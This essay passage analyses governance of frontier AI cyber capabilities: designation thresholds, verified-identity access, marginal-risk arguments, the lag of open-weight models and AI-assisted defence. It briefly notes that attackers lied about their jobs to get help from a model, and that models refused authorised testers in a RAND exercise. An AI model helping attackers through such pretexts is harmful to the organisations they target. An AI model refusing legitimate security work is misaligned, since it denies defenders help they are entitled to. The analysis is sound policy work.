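The test results don't conclusively justify the designation. Both halves of OpenAI's definition mention hardened targets, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target in Irregular's tests. Its later success on AISI's Zero Energy range is stronger evidence, but that range had a misconfigured router and no security team. I think OpenAI was right to act before the evidence was conclusive, because it could lift a restriction later but could not undo an attack.

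The case also tested whether OpenAI would follow its own framework. In April 2025, OpenAI had committed to halting development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, which suggests that it hadn't finished the update when Astra approached the threshold. The pause on 7 August covered only the work that did not meet the new controls.

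### Access by verified identity

A security tester who has permission to break into a company may send a model exactly the same request as a criminal who doesn't. The wording doesn't show which of them sent it, and the criminal can lie about his job, as the operators of GTG-1002 did. A model that has to guess may refuse legitimate requests. In RAND's trial, half of the volunteers with AI had a model refuse to answer, even though they were taking part in an authorised exercise.

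Developers now sort requests by how dangerous they are. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Anthropic divides cyber activity into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Dual-use activity is work that both attackers and defenders do. According to Guru and colleagues, the company blocks prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware, as soon as someone requests it. It sends high-risk dual-use work through a Cyber Verification Program so that defenders can continue their work.

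In October 2024, Anthropic planned to vet partners for their trustworthiness and the benefit of their work before adjusting its safeguards for them (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI calls its version of this arrangement trust-based access. Google DeepMind also lists user verification among its possible safeguards.

A hypothetical example illustrates what verification can achieve. Suppose 9,900 testers and 100 criminals ask for help with exploiting a flaw. A filter that reads their requests refuses 10% of the testers by mistake and lets through 10% of the criminals. An identity check also turns away 10% of the testers, who have no employer to vouch for them or don't want to apply, but it lets through only 5% of the criminals.

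| Policy | Testers refused | Criminals helped |
|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 0 | 100 |
| Filter requests by their wording | 990 | 10 |
| Help only verified people | 990 | 5 |

The filter is right nine times in ten, but it refuses 11 testers for every criminal it stops because there are so many more testers. Verifying users improves on this only if checking people is more accurate than reading their requests. It probably is for most novices, since rewording a request takes a minute, while passing as a security company takes money and planning. Verification would be less effective against a state that can set up a real company, or someone like the GTG-10007 student, who had interned at a security firm. Criminals who already trade in stolen passwords would also have a reason to steal verified accounts.

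The 990 refused testers would not be the same people under the two policies. Verification is easier for large security companies than for students, independent researchers and the one person who looks after a small charity's computers. It therefore tends to give the most help to organisations that were already fairly well protected.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities. Verified access is an attempt to do both. Judging it would require knowing how many criminals have passed the checks and how many defenders have given up, but nobody seems to have published either number.

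### The marginal-risk argument

Some researchers think developers and governments focus too much on what a model can do and too little on how much risk it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this argument about open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed that anyone who claims a model is dangerous should identify the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then show how much the model adds to that risk and consider how easily defenders could respond. When they applied this test to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had not shown any marginal risk.

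The argument is clearly strong for a model that writes ransomware, because leaked ransomware is free. Withholding such a model would inconvenience programmers and hardly affect criminals. If developers didn't compare a model with what criminals can already get, they would have to withhold nearly every tool useful for security work.

One objection to measuring uplift against the models already available is that small uplifts compound. Suppose developers withhold a model only if it makes attackers at least 20% more successful than those models do. If each new model adds 15%, none would be withheld, because each release raises the baseline for the next. After five releases, attackers would be about twice as successful as they were at the start (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01).

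A fixed comparator avoids this, and the developers use one in some of their definitions. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. OpenAI tracks only risks that nobody could have brought about with existing tools, and gives the tools of 2021 as an example. But the developers use a moving comparator again when they decide whether to release a model. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would probably add little risk.

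OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Without that last condition, two companies could keep loosening their safeguards in response to each other.

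Anthropic instead requires the board and an independent trust, as well as the chief executive, to agree if this sort of reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to what competitors have already made possible. That seems the right approach, because comparing a model with competitors' models helps in deciding about a single release, but only a fixed baseline shows how far all the releases together have lowered the need for expertise.

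### A lead of four to seven months

Restrictions on a closed model matter only while attackers can't get the same ability elsewhere. No company can ban someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, and in July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

AISI had also estimated that the length of the tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate holds, closed models can do tasks 1.8 times as long as open models can if open models lag by four months, and 2.8 times as long if they lag by seven.

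If the lag applies to GPT-5.3-Codex, open-weight models would have matched it between June and September 2026, about when OpenAI was deciding what to do about Astra. They would match Astra between January and April 2027. These dates assume that the lag stays the same and that tests of open-weight models capture what matters in a real attack, neither of which is certain.

Supporters of the marginal-risk argument can take this as a reason not to restrict closed models much, because the ability will soon be available anyway. Opponents can reply that a comparison made at release leaves out later models. A closed model may look acceptable because it has good safeguards and a company monitoring its users, but the open-weight model that follows will have neither. Releasing the closed model may even make the open-weight model arrive sooner, because other developers can train their models on the closed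 model's answers.

I think restrictions can still help even with the lag, because defenders who get a powerful model several months before most attackers can use it to find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have found first. How much this helps depends on how fast people install the fixes. The British agencies estimate that one device in ten still lacks the fix for a critical flaw after four months, so the shortest lead in AISI's range would leave many devices exposed.

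### Help for defenders

There is good evidence that AI can find and repair software flaws. In August 2025, in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, the competing teams' systems worked without human help on widely used open-source software. They found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. Today's models are much more capable than those available then.

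Evidence about stopping a live attack is more limited. The best comes from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose defending agents stopped some attacks but not others.

Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of offence alone omit the help that AI gives defenders. Suppose that attackers succeed against 4% of the companies they target, that AI raises this to 8% if a company's defences haven't changed, and that the rate falls to 2% if the company uses AI for its own defence. The next table shows how the average success rate changes as more companies use AI for defence.

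| Share of companies that defend themselves with AI | Average success rate of attackers |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| One third | 6% |
| Two thirds | 4% |
| All | 2% |

An offence-only test would show that attackers' success rate had doubled in all four cases. Whether companies are better or worse off than before depends on how many of them adopt the defence, which no test of a model can measure. If two thirds of companies are protected, the average success rate is the same as before, but the unprotected third is twice as likely to fall victim. Attackers who can recognise the unprotected companies will concentrate on them, which will raise the average again.

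Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for a model that reaches its cyber capability level, partly because automated defence and other adaptation could limit the damage. This forecast may turn out to be right, but it is more plausible for a large software company than for a small hospital.

Sperisen and colleagues think future tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more and are harder to build, and the result depends on how good the defenders are. A useful test would therefore report several results for the same model, ranging from no defenders to a skilled team with its own agents.

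### Measuring the bottleneck

Testers who can't study everything this carefully have to prioritize. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on the bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises its members to identify the stages at which an attacker would need AI or gain most from it.

OpenAI's High threshold already includes bottlenecks, but it specifies automated attacks and the discovery of flaws. Those are the right things to measure for a botnet operator, who needs a flaw shared by millions of devices. A spy depends more on staying hidden, the skill at which GPT-6 Astra had barely improved. An extortionist may most need to reach the backups and persuade the victim to pay.

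A developer could test the ransomware case by giving novices a foothold in a defended network and measuring how many reach the backups, the step that matters, with its own agent, with an open-weight agent and with ordinary tools. Comparing the results would show how much uplift the developer's agent gives over each of the two alternatives. The developer would have to repeat the test with each major model, because once a model helps novices past one bottleneck, a different one limits them.

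Aguirre and colleagues also want regulators to require developers to report the uplift their models may provide. They recommend that developers and threat-intelligence firms together build a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI to actual attacks. Developers could then check whether the novices who did well in a test resemble the people breaking into companies.
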